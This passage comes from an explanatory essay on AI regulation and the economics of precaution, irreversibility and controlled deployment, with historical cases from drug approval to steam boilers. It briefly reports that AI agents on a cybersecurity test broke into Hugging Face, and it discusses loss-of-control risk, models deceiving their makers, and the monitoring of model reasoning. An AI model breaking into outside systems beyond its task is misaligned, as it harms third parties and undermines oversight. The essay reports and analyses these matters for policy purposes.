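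*Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI, describes the same dilemma and adds that governments take a long time to build the capacity to regulate well. If they wait until the uncertainty clears, they may have nobody ready to act. Hiring and training inspectors now would not commit them to any particular rule. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had mostly asked for measures like this, such as transparency laws and better data on jobs, because nobody yet knew what form AI's effects would take. He no longer thought such measures were enough.

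### Learning from small failures

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, gave the classic reply in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued, as Thierer later did, that societies become safer mostly through trial and error. The same object often both protects and harms, as a vaccine does, and people learn the balance by using it. He also argued that wealth makes people safer, because a rich city survives an earthquake better than a poor one. Rules that slow growth can therefore cause deaths even when they prevent the accidents they target.

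He contrasted anticipation, guarding against predicted dangers, with resilience, the ability to recover from dangers nobody predicted. Suppose a city faces ten equally likely disasters, one of which will happen. Full protection against each costs 10, and the city has a budget of 30. If it protects itself against three, it has a 30% chance of avoiding all the damage. If it instead spends the 30 on hospitals and emergency crews, it is certain to halve the damage, whichever disaster happens. But if experts can narrow the list to four, protecting against three gives a 75% chance of avoiding all the damage, and anticipation becomes the better choice.

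Wildavsky accepted this, and favoured anticipation where people understand a danger well and have good reason to expect it. His argument is strongest for dangers that are numerous, obscure and survivable, and much weaker for a disaster that would also destroy the hospitals and crews, because nobody would be left to learn from the error.

### The victims of caution

Drug regulation provides the best evidence on the drawbacks of precaution. Around 1960 the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused to approve it without better evidence, which spared most American families. In 1962 Congress responded by requiring companies to prove that new drugs worked. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that this law had cut the number of new drugs by more than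 half, with no clear improvement in their quality.

People who die waiting for a drug rarely know that it exists, so a regulator who delays a good drug will probably never hear from the victims. But a regulator who approves a dangerous drug will be notorious for it. Regulators therefore have a reason to be too slow.

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, who would work to deadlines. Tomas Philipson and three co-authors estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that patients gained between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life from the faster approvals. Their extreme upper limit for the years lost to drugs later withdrawn as unsafe was about 56,000. But Daniel Carpenter and his co-authors found in the same year that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons.

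These results count against slow safeguards more than against safeguards in general. The companies still had to prove that their drugs were safe and effective, and much of the gain came from having enough staff to check.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply Wildavsky's preference for resilience to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term does not imply that AI will be unimportant. They expect its effects to take decades, because hospitals, banks and other organisations adopt new methods slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

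They doubt that anyone can make AI safe by changing the model alone. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a salesman or a thief, so it makes more sense to improve the filters on the receiving end. They want governments to fund defences, collect incident reports, protect whistleblowers and reduce uncertainty about AI's effects. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few trusted companies, because such limits are hard to enforce, concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if one of those companies fails.

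Narayanan and Kapoor's advice on defences is good whatever one thinks of their forecast. The weak point is their expectation that slow adoption will leave time to react. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in didn't depend on any customer adopting the agents. Slow adoption protects office workers from sudden change, but not outsiders from a model that its developer is still running internally. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that Hugging Face survived, which is what resilience means, and that it is better to prepare for many more incidents like this than to rely on preventing them all.

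### Five rules for frontier developers

In November 2026, Amodei proposed five principles for American legislation. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, nevertheless outlines them in detail.

| Principle | What a developer would have to do | Who would enforce it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess the dangers before training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents | Regulators or independent evaluators | Staff time and some secrecy |
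| Testing and auditing | Submit to tests for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks | A government agency or testers it licenses, with government able to block a model | Delays, and lost sales if a model fails |
| Embedded evaluators | Give inspectors the kind of access employees have | Government inspectors or licensed private ones | Possible leaks of trade secrets |
| Speed limit | Wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones | An agency that could lengthen the wait | Slower progress |
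| Pacing | Hold back models above set capability levels until safety and security catch up | A qualified agency | A halt that could last a long time |

These rules are stricter than a licence to sell because they apply to training and internal use as well as to release, and because the last principle would let the agency block a model without showing that it posed an imminent danger. Amodei names the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body within the US Commerce Department, as a candidate for the job. Companies would remain liable for harm even if they had complied with the new requirements, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

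The most unusual idea is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better successors without human help. In a passage Gupta quotes in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Amodei compares the required wait between models to a "control rod", which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Suppose a company builds a model every four months, or three a year. If AI cuts the work to one month, the company could build twelve a year, but a two-month wait after each model would limit it to four. The rule constrains the company more as automation speeds up, and a two-month wait allows at most six models a year however fast the work becomes.

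But four a year is still more than three, and the wait does not limit how much better each model is than the last. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI objects in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further, banning superintelligent AI permanently and pausing advanced development until federal rules exist.

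A waiting period would set developers back, though it is hard to measure by how much. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's remark that even six weeks is "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Each company would lose less ground if all of them had to wait than if it waited alone, which is a good argument for a law. Customers could still use the new model during the waiting period, so the public would only get later models somewhat later.

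### Who checks the inspectors

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines an earlier framework under which CAISI would evaluate models before release but could not block them, and a developer could release its model if the agency missed its deadline. How well such a rule works depends on the agency's staffing, as the history of the FDA also suggests. Because there are only about five frontier companies to inspect, the institute thinks government assessors might be faster than a private industry built from scratch.

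Private inspectors also have a reason to report favourably if the company they inspect chooses and pays them. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the factories then polluted less. Judging whether an AI model might deceive its makers is harder than measuring smoke, but who pays the evaluator probably matters there too, so a licence alone would not make an evaluator independent.

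thezvi supports Amodei's principles but worries that a careless company could write a risk report that meets the letter of the law and little else. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, whose essay Common Dreams summarises, have a deeper objection. They argue that scientists cannot yet reliably tell what dangers a model will pose, so a regulator who approves models one by one may simply put an official stamp on dangerous work. If they are right, better-paid and more independent inspectors would not help much, because they would not know what to look for.

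### A ceiling on prediction

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a limit in November 2026 that doesn't require anyone to foresee particular dangers. It uses perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text or code one piece (a token) at a time. If a model gives the *i*-th token that actually appears a probability of *pᵢ*, its log-perplexity over *N* tokens is

*L* = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p₁* + ln *p₂* + … + ln *p_N*)

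A lower *L* means better predictions. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on code that OpenAI had kept out of its training data, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. A later model began solving open problems in mathematics at about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

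These steps look small, and nobody knew in advance what abilities would appear at each one. Pachocki expects more to appear between 0.70 and 0.68. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he admitted OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. This is Collingridge's dilemma. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a score they will not go below until they can monitor models better, for instance with a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning. The limit would depend on what people can check, which they may know, so they could set it without predicting what the next model will do.

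Only developers would enforce the AI limits that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed. He set no first limit and no date, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that he did not specify who would verify that a company had reached the milestone. OpenAI has already sacrificed something by showing its scores to competitors. Companies would sacrifice more if monitoring improved slowly and they had to leave better models unbuilt.

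Perplexity also has a serious limitation, which Pachocki acknowledges. It tracks the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and misses what developers add afterwards, such as step-by-step reasoning. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although almost three years separated them. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 might therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress until late 2025. Companies also use different data and split text differently, so their scores are hard to compare. Pachocki proposes combining perplexity with other measurements, and any workable limit would have to rely heavily on those.

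A week later, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman built on this in *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they argued that even a perfectly aligned system, one that shares its makers' aims, could slip beyond human control. They also complained that OpenAI has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards, a problem that a voluntary limit does not solve.

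### Public supervision

Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission from 2021 to 2025, does not want companies to set the limits at all. In an essay written before Amodei published his five principles, she objected to his earlier suggestion that AI companies be exempt from antitrust law so that they could slow down together. She cites Meta as a warning. The company began overseeing itself around 2018, and jury trials later revealed that it had concealed evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers.

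Khan would begin with existing laws, under which victims can sue over defective products and negligence, state attorneys general can bring cases, and prosecutors can charge executives personally. Enforcing these laws is mostly self-correction. As safeguards, she wants Congress to consider mandatory tests for advanced systems, independent supervision, and breaking up companies that control a critical technology along with its inputs and distribution.

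Breaking up a company would mean years of litigation and might leave the resulting companies with less money for safety research. It would also create more developers to inspect, and perhaps a fiercer race between them, but each would have less power over the people who write the rules. Khan does not estimate how large these drawbacks would be. She does admit that the institutions her plan depends on are in poor condition, describing a Congress distorted by money, courts that go easy on corporate lawbreaking and an executive branch that no longer enforces the law against the wealthy.

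Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, also thinks AI safety needs more than self-regulation. In 2020 he, Phil Verveer and Gene Kimmelman proposed a new federal agency for digital platforms. Experts from inside and outside the industry would draft codes of conduct, and the agency would approve and enforce them. The rules could then change faster than statutes, and a public body would still have the final say. However, Congress would have to create and fund the agency, and the companies would still help write the codes.

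Khan and Amodei now agree on more than their essays suggest. Both want to make testing compulsory and keep liability. They differ most over whether companies should be allowed to coordinate and whether private evaluators can replace public ones.

### Do the rules protect incumbents?

Hot Air argues that Amodei's plan would protect the big American AI companies from competition and draw its inspectors from a safety movement that has close ties to Anthropic. A startup founder quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) says that companies with large legal teams would write the rules.

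The strength of this objection depends on which models the rules cover. Suppose a frontier model costs $1 billion to train and compliance costs $20 million. A newcomer who can afford the training will not give up because of the compliance costs. But if the rules also cover models trained with a hundredth of the computing power, at a cost of perhaps $10 million, compliance will triple the total cost. Hot Air repeats a claim that draft legislation circulated by Anthropic set the threshold at about a hundredth of the computing power used for today's largest models, and a tenth of the level in California's and New York's laws. If that is true, the draft would protect incumbents far more than Amodei's essay implies.

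The speed limit, by contrast, holds back whoever has the most capable model and gives everyone else time to catch up. Some of those rivals are Chinese, and an American law would not bind them. Amodei proposes blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cutting off Chinese access to data centres outside China. If Chinese developers get around those controls, they will gain on the developers who obey the law.

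Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with many of the principles but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says the only federal bill it has backed was an industry draft from October 2026, which would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it threatened imminent catastrophe. He suggests that someone write the strong bill Amodei's essay describes and ask Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports that bill.

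## Whether the harm can be undone

Whether a safeguard is worth the time and money depends heavily on whether people could undo the harm it prevents. Trial and error, which Wildavsky and Thierer both recommend, works only if someone survives the error, notices it and can still change course. A cook who ruins a soup can make another one tomorrow, but a soup with poisonous mushrooms may kill everyone who eats it, and in that case only other people can learn from the mistake.

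Irreversibility comes in degrees, and withdrawing a technology is not the same as repairing the damage it did.

| Degree | Example | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Costly to reverse | A travel agency's chatbot gives customers wrong advice about cancellations | Replace the chatbot and pay refunds |
| Slow to reverse | Gases that thin the ozone layer | Stop the emissions and wait for decades |
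| Permanent for the victims | Birth defects from thalidomide | Protect later patients and compensate the injured |
| Permanent for everyone | Human extinction | Nothing |

Market pressure works best in the first row. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives the example of a travel agency that loses its reputation when its AI makes mistakes, and so has a reason to pay for a safer model. He deliberately leaves catastrophic risks out of his analysis.

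Many historical corrections belong in the third row. The American drug law of 1962, for instance, came too late for the children thalidomide had already injured. When historians write that society corrected a harm, often the harm only stopped happening to new people, though that can still be a great success.

The harm a technology does can become harder to undo as the technology spreads. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) gives the example of schools, which may be unable to give up chatbots once teaching depends on them, even if pupils turn out to be learning less.

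### When waiting pays

Two papers from 1974 explained why irreversibility is a reason to wait, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. One was by the French economist Claude Henry. The other, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, concerned the development of wild land whose future value nobody yet knew.

Suppose a technology yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods but has a 20% chance of being harmful. People will find out whether it is harmful after the first period, even if they haven't deployed it. If it is harmful and they can withdraw it, they lose only the second benefit. If they can't withdraw it, the second period brings a loss of 60 instead.

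| | Deploy now | Wait one period, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| People can withdraw it | 10 + 0.8 × 10 = 18 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |
| They cannot withdraw it | 10 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = 6 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |
| They cannot withdraw it, and the benefit is 15 | 15 + 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 60 = 15 | 0.8 × 15 = 12 |

In the second row, deploying now is worth more than nothing, so it would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, but waiting is worth more. In the third row, the benefit is larger, which makes deploying now better than waiting.

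The general rule is short. Let *b* be the benefit in each period, *p* the chance of harm and *L* the irreversible loss. Deploying now is worth *b* + (1 − *p*)*b* − *pL*, and waiting is worth (1 − *p*)*b*. The second-period benefit appears in both, so it cancels. People should deploy now only if

*b* > *pL*

that is, if one period's benefit exceeds the expected irreversible loss. Here *pL* is 12, which is more than 10 and less than 15.

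Quasi-option value is the value that the chance to learn adds to waiting. Officials who ignored that chance would value deploying in the second period at 8 − 12, or −4, so they would compare deploying now, worth 6, with never deploying, worth 0. The chance to learn raises the value of holding back from 0 to 8, so the quasi-option value is 8. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, warned against confusing this with the net advantage of waiting, which is only 2 here. When the benefit is 15, the quasi-option value rises to 12, but deploying now is better than waiting by 3. Arrow and Fisher never claimed that an irreversible step is always a mistake.

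Firms already make this kind of calculation about their own investments. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) analyses companies that could lock themselves into an AI system just before a better one comes out, and finds no general rule for whether to move quickly or wait. A small trial is worthwhile if the company can keep using what it learns when the model changes. But a firm has no similar reason to avoid locking in others.

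The rule's answer also depends heavily on numbers nobody knows. With a loss of 60 and a benefit of 10, waiting is better if the chance of harm is above about 17%. If the loss is 6,000 instead, waiting is better if the chance is above 1 in 600. Two people can agree on the rule and still reach opposite conclusions about AI, because past data can't show whether the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000.

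### Slow adoption of a fast technology

Acemoglu and Lensman apply the same reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, every industry uses an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology is dangerous, a disaster will reveal this at some unknown date, and some industries that have switched will be unable to go back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming.

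In a slightly simplified form, an industry should switch once

*N* − *O* > *μλη* × [ *O* / (*ρ* − *g*) + (*δ* − 1) × *N* / (*ρ* − *G*) ]

*N* is the industry's yearly output with the new technology, which grows at rate *G*, and *O* is its yearly output with the old technology, which grows at rate *g*. *μ* is the chance that the new technology is dangerous, *λ* is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if the technology is dangerous, and *η* is the chance that the industry then can't switch back. *δ* is the yearly damage after a disaster, as a multiple of the new technology's output, and *ρ* is the discount rate. The left side is this year's gain from switching and the right side is the expected permanent loss, so this is the two-period rule applied to each industry every year.

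For an illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous and an average wait of 20 years for the disaster if it is. Half of the industries would be stuck, and the damage would be between one and five times their output. The old technology grows by 2% a year. Their formula then gives these results:

| Years without a disaster | Chance that the technology is dangerous | Share of industries that should have switched if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year | Share if it grows by 3.8% a year |
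|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

In this model, a more capable technology should spread more slowly after the early years because it also does more damage when it goes wrong, and that damage keeps growing. Delaying adoption also sacrifices relatively little when most of the gains lie far in the future. If the possible damage is smaller than the technology's output, this effect reverses and faster growth favours faster adoption.

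The switch is slow partly because the new technology begins no better than the old one, so switching gains nothing in the first year. If it began 50% better, about 12% of industries should switch at once in the slower-growing case. The model also breaks down if growth exceeds the discount rate, which is 4% here, so it cannot represent the 10% annual growth that some people expect from AI. The 40 and 60 years are therefore better read as an example of how strong the case for waiting can be than as a timetable.

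Private firms move too fast in the model because they bear only part of the damage. In one version, a firm whose industry would suffer damage of four times output counts only two times output, because each firm bears the square root of the full multiple. With the slower-growing technology, that firm switches after about 29 years, although waiting about 40 years would be best for society.

Industries may also adopt a new technology in the wrong order. A social media platform that could profit from mass disinformation would be among the first to adopt the technology that produces it, even if the disinformation were disastrous for a democracy. A single tax on using the technology would slow adoption in every industry but could not change this order. A different tax for each industry could, but officials would have to know a lot about each one. Acemoglu and Lensman also suggest barring the technology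 from the most dangerous uses until more is known, while letting other industries adopt it.

*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) finds the same bias with a different harm: people who rely too much on AI can lose the ability to diagnose unfamiliar problems. Each user gives this loss less weight than society does, so use can pass a threshold beyond which the ability collapses. Moderate use may still benefit both the user and society.

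### If people learn only by using it

In the two-period example, people learn whether the technology is harmful simply by waiting. If they can learn this only by deploying it, those who wait know no more in the second period than in the first. Deploying later is then worth −4, never deploying is worth 0 and deploying now is worth 6. Deploying now is therefore the best choice, although with the same numbers it was better to wait when waiting revealed the harm.

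Long before the debate about AI, the economists Fisher and Hanemann accepted that the case for waiting can fail when development is the only way to get information. An oil company, for instance, may have to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed. But Fisher and Hanemann thought most environmental questions were different. Biologists, for example, can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants without cutting the forest down.

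Gans's *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) raises the same objection to Acemoglu and Lensman, who assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate however many industries use the technology. In Gans's model, the chance of noticing a harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI. He also lets the harm begin in the first period. Suppose the technology brings a benefit of 10 in each period and, if it is harmful, damage of 60, with no discounting. Officials who can never learn whether it is harmful should deploy it only if the chance of harm is below 1 in 6, or about 17%. If full use would reveal the harm and they could then withdraw the technology, they should accept a chance of up to 2 in 7, or about 29%.

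He compares each case with one in which officials learn nothing. An optimist here is someone who expects the benefits to outweigh the harm on average.

| How officials learn | Effect on early adoption if they can withdraw AI | Effect if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, often faster for a pessimist |
| In the laboratory, or simply with time | None | Slower for an optimist, none for a pessimist |

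So irreversibility makes an optimist more cautious in either case. A pessimist who would otherwise reject AI may want some early use, because it could show their fears were wrong.

Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as effects that are hard to assess without real use. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a chatbot gives false medical advice, but not how a generation of students will study once they all have chatbots.

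In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans grants that some of AI's effects may be hard to reverse and proposes small experiments instead of a pause. Suppose people in the two-period example deploy the technology at a tenth of full scale, and this is enough to reveal any harm. They gain 1 in the first period. In the second, they expand fully if the technology is safe, which adds an expected 8, and are stuck with a tenth of the loss if it isn't, which subtracts 1.2. The trial is worth 7.8, more than the 6 from deploying at once and almost as much as free information.

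But a trial has to be large enough to show the harm. If a tenth of full use has a 10% chance of revealing it, as Gans's model assumes, the trial is worth just 0.6, and the best first step is about 92% of full deployment. Similarly, a drug trial with 3,000 patients will probably miss a reaction that affects one person in 10,000.

Learning through use also requires a warning before the worst harm. A warning is likely with misinformation, which does damage in small pieces. There may also be one for AI systems that escape human control, if minor failures in weak systems come before major failures in strong ones. If the first clear sign of danger is a catastrophe, faster deployment brings it sooner without giving people smaller failures to learn from.

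Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. They recommend that a regulator cap how far a developer may scale up a technology in each period, and change the cap as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the speed it would choose if it were in charge.

No other policy has a better worst case than the cap, even if the developer knows more than the regulator. The proof assumes that the developer is more willing to take risks than society is, because it keeps more of the gains or bears less of the harm. If such a developer wants to go too fast, the cap stops it. If it goes more slowly than the cap allows, it has probably learned something worrying, and its caution benefits everyone. Among policies with this guarantee, the cap is also the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon partway through.

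Amodei's waiting period limits how often a company can take a step, while this cap would limit the size of each step. A regulator would need a way to measure the steps, though, and the trouble with perplexity shows how hard that is. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say where to set the cap. In June 2026, before METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, they judged that the 2023 call for a pause in training had been premature, because people had since learned a great deal from more powerful models without significant harm.

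### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for becoming rich. In his model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to use it. All the growth and risk from those years then arrive at once, and if people survive, they keep their new standard of living forever.

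Running the AI for one more year is worthwhile as long as

*δ* × *v* < *g*

In this model, *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the growth rate, and *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts consumption per person at about $40,000, so *v* is about 6. If the risk is 1% a year, the expected loss over the next year is 6% of a year's consumption and the gain is 10%, so society should go ahead. If the risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12% and society should stop at once.

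As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable to them, so at some point they should stop even at the lower risk. How soon that happens depends on how quickly the value they get from extra wealth declines.

| What each doubling of consumption adds to wellbeing | Years to run the AI at a risk of 1% a year | Consumption afterwards, compared with today | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
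| The same as the last doubling | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| Half as much as the last one | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| A quarter as much as the last one | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

In the last two rows, wellbeing has a ceiling. In the middle row, with Jones's numbers, even infinite wealth would raise wellbeing by only a sixth, so no amount of money could justify a risk above 1 in 7.

Jones acknowledges that he made up the 1% and 2% figures, and his model is more useful for explaining a disagreement than for settling it. Two people who agree about the danger can reach opposite conclusions if one thinks being 55 times richer would be wonderful and the other thinks it would be only slightly better than being twice as rich. The model also leaves out learning, since nobody in it can pause to study the AI or make it safer. Doing so might matter most, because in the model society should shut the AI down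 if the risk is 2% a year but use it if the risk is 1%.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million at which American policymakers value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over twenty years, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year. In most of the scenarios he tried, spending at least 1% of GDP was worthwhile even if future generations counted for nothing. In a draft, Jones compared this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a risk of death of roughly 0.3%. According to Stanford GSB (2026), 1% of GDP is more than $310 billion a year, and the optimal spending exceeds 20% of GDP in some of his scenarios.

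In Platypus Economics, the economist Justin Wolfers compares this with airbags. Airbags cost Americans about $6 billion a year and save about 5,000 lives, or $1.2 million per life, which is a bargain if a life is worth $10 million. By the same standard, spending $310 billion a year on AI safety for twenty years would pay for itself if it cut the chance that all 340 million Americans die by about 0.2 percentage points. Engineers can count the lives airbags save, but nobody knows how much safety $310 billion would buy, and Jones's conclusion depends on that.

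Wolfers also discloses that Jones was on leave from Stanford in 2026 and working at Anthropic. Both papers date from before the move.

### Do richer societies buy more safety?

Jones's reasoning suggests that growth might eventually make people safer. In the middle row of his table, when someone's consumption doubles, the value they place on a year of life rises from 6 years of consumption to 13. Richer people should therefore be willing to give up a larger share of their income for safety.

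Leopold Aschenbrenner developed a theory of extinction risk in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), which he later revised with Philip Trammell. As Acemoglu and Lensman describe the first version, the risk rises with consumption until society moves enough research into reducing it, and then falls. Jones describes the middle stage as a "time of perils", when people are advanced enough to face great dangers but too poor to spend enough on protection.

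If a dangerous stage of development is temporary, it might be safer to hurry through it. Suppose the stage carries a 1% risk each year. If it lasts 50 years, the total risk is about 39%. If faster growth shortens it to 25 years, the total falls to about 22%. This is a good argument about dangers that persist while a society stays at one stage, such as a standoff between nuclear powers. But if the danger comes from the inventions themselves, and getting through the stage takes 50 inventions with a 1% risk each, the total is about 39% at any speed. Hurrying could even raise it by leaving less time to make each invention safe. Much of the danger people fear from AI comes from the inventions themselves.

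The theory also holds only if somebody pays for safety. Aschenbrenner and Trammell derive the fall in risk from the best possible policy, chosen by a planner who counts everyone's lives. A market would not make the same choice. Suppose 340 million people could cut their risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points if each paid $1,000. At $10 million per life, the reduction is worth $10,000 to each of them, ten times the price. But someone who pays $1,000 alone gets only a 340-millionth of that reduction, which is worth about three-thousandths of a cent to them. However rich these people become, none of them will buy the protection unless something makes the others pay as well.

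The owners of an AI company would die in a catastrophe too, so they have some reason to be careful. But they weigh the danger to themselves against profits that go largely to them, while the risk also falls on eight billion other people. A developer that sets the level of risk sets it for everyone, though people would not all choose the same level. Jones points out that poor people would accept more danger for growth than rich people would, because extra consumption matters more to the poor.

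### Waiting can do permanent harm too

Deaths caused by delaying a cure are as irreversible as deaths caused by a bad drug. For this reason, Jones makes one large exception to the caution in his results. If AI cures diseases as well as making people richer, its benefits include extra years of life, which do not lose their value in the way that extra wealth does. If AI medicine would raise someone's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 80, that person would gain years on average by accepting any risk of immediate death below 50%. Jones calculates that even people who get little from extra wealth might accept about a 25% risk of extinction if AI halved death rates. He reports that this kind of result holds when he gives the future much more weight.

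His calculation compares using AI with never using it, but a delay would only postpone the medical benefits. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would one day prevent a third of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 20 million more deaths. With about eight billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it loses if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points. Counting years of life instead of lives would lower that threshold, because most people who die of disease are old, and counting people not yet born would lower it much further.

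Reducing the danger by a quarter of a percentage point is feasible if the danger is 10% and a year of research could cut it by a tenth, but impossible if the danger is only 0.1%. The figure of 20 million may also be too high, because researchers could still use current models during a delay to the next frontier model, and new drugs would still need years of trials.

Precaution can also cause permanent losses. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy can be as irreversible as the damage it prevents, for instance when people spend money on equipment that has only one use. Germany could not easily reopen its nuclear plants once it had begun to dismantle them. A rule that expires or comes up for review preserves more choice than one that makes an industry scrap its equipment.

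A delay is also useful only if people learn something from it. In the two-period example, waiting was worth 8 because one period was certain to reveal any harm. If the chance of revealing it is only 50%, waiting is worth 2, and deploying now, at 6, is better. Waiting is the better choice only if that chance is above about 83%. Governments can raise it by paying for research and giving independent scientists access to the models. If they do neither, they may face the same decision after a year's pause with hardly any more evidence.

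## Whether correction has come in time: steam boilers, leaded petrol and CFCs

The histories of steam boilers, leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) give some idea of how long it takes to correct a harmful technology. Boilers exploded, and leaded petrol put poisonous lead into city air. CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, thinned the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. People eventually brought all three under control, but the cases differ in who suffered the harm, who acted first, and how much damage remained afterwards.

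### Exploding boilers

In 1803 one of the Cornish engineer Richard Trevithick's high-pressure boilers exploded at Greenwich and killed three men. Trevithick complained that Boulton and Watt, who sold low-pressure engines, were spreading the news in newspapers and private letters. He added a second safety valve and a lead plug that would melt if the boiler overheated. Market pressure worked well here because a competitor had reason to publicise the danger and the maker to fix it.

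It worked much less well on American rivers. In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), the historian of technology John Burke cites an official estimate that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848. Owners said that self-interest was enough protection, because an explosion destroyed the boat. But western steamboats lasted only about five years on average, so owners had little to lose, and passengers liked speed. Engineers also disagreed about why boilers burst. Some blamed hydrogen or electricity until the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia, partly with federal money, ran experiments in the 1830s that pointed to more ordinary causes such as low water and weak metal.

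In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* blew up at Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. Congress passed a law that July requiring regular inspections, but it gave the inspectors no standards to apply, and explosions continued. A much stricter law in 1852 capped steam pressure, required a yearly test of each boiler at one and a half times its working pressure, and required engineers and pilots to have licences. Explosion deaths on passenger boats then fell, though the law exempted ferries and tugs. The law did not prevent the *Sultana* from exploding on the Mississippi in April 1865, probably killing more than 1,100 people, most of them Union soldiers returning from Confederate prisons. An inspector had approved the boat about two weeks earlier, but since then a mechanic had hurriedly patched a leaking boiler, and officers had crammed more than 2,000 people onto a boat licensed for 376.

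Congress made the first effective correction to American steamboats, 36 years after the first explosion in the official count. Factories provide better evidence for private correction.

### Insurers who inspected

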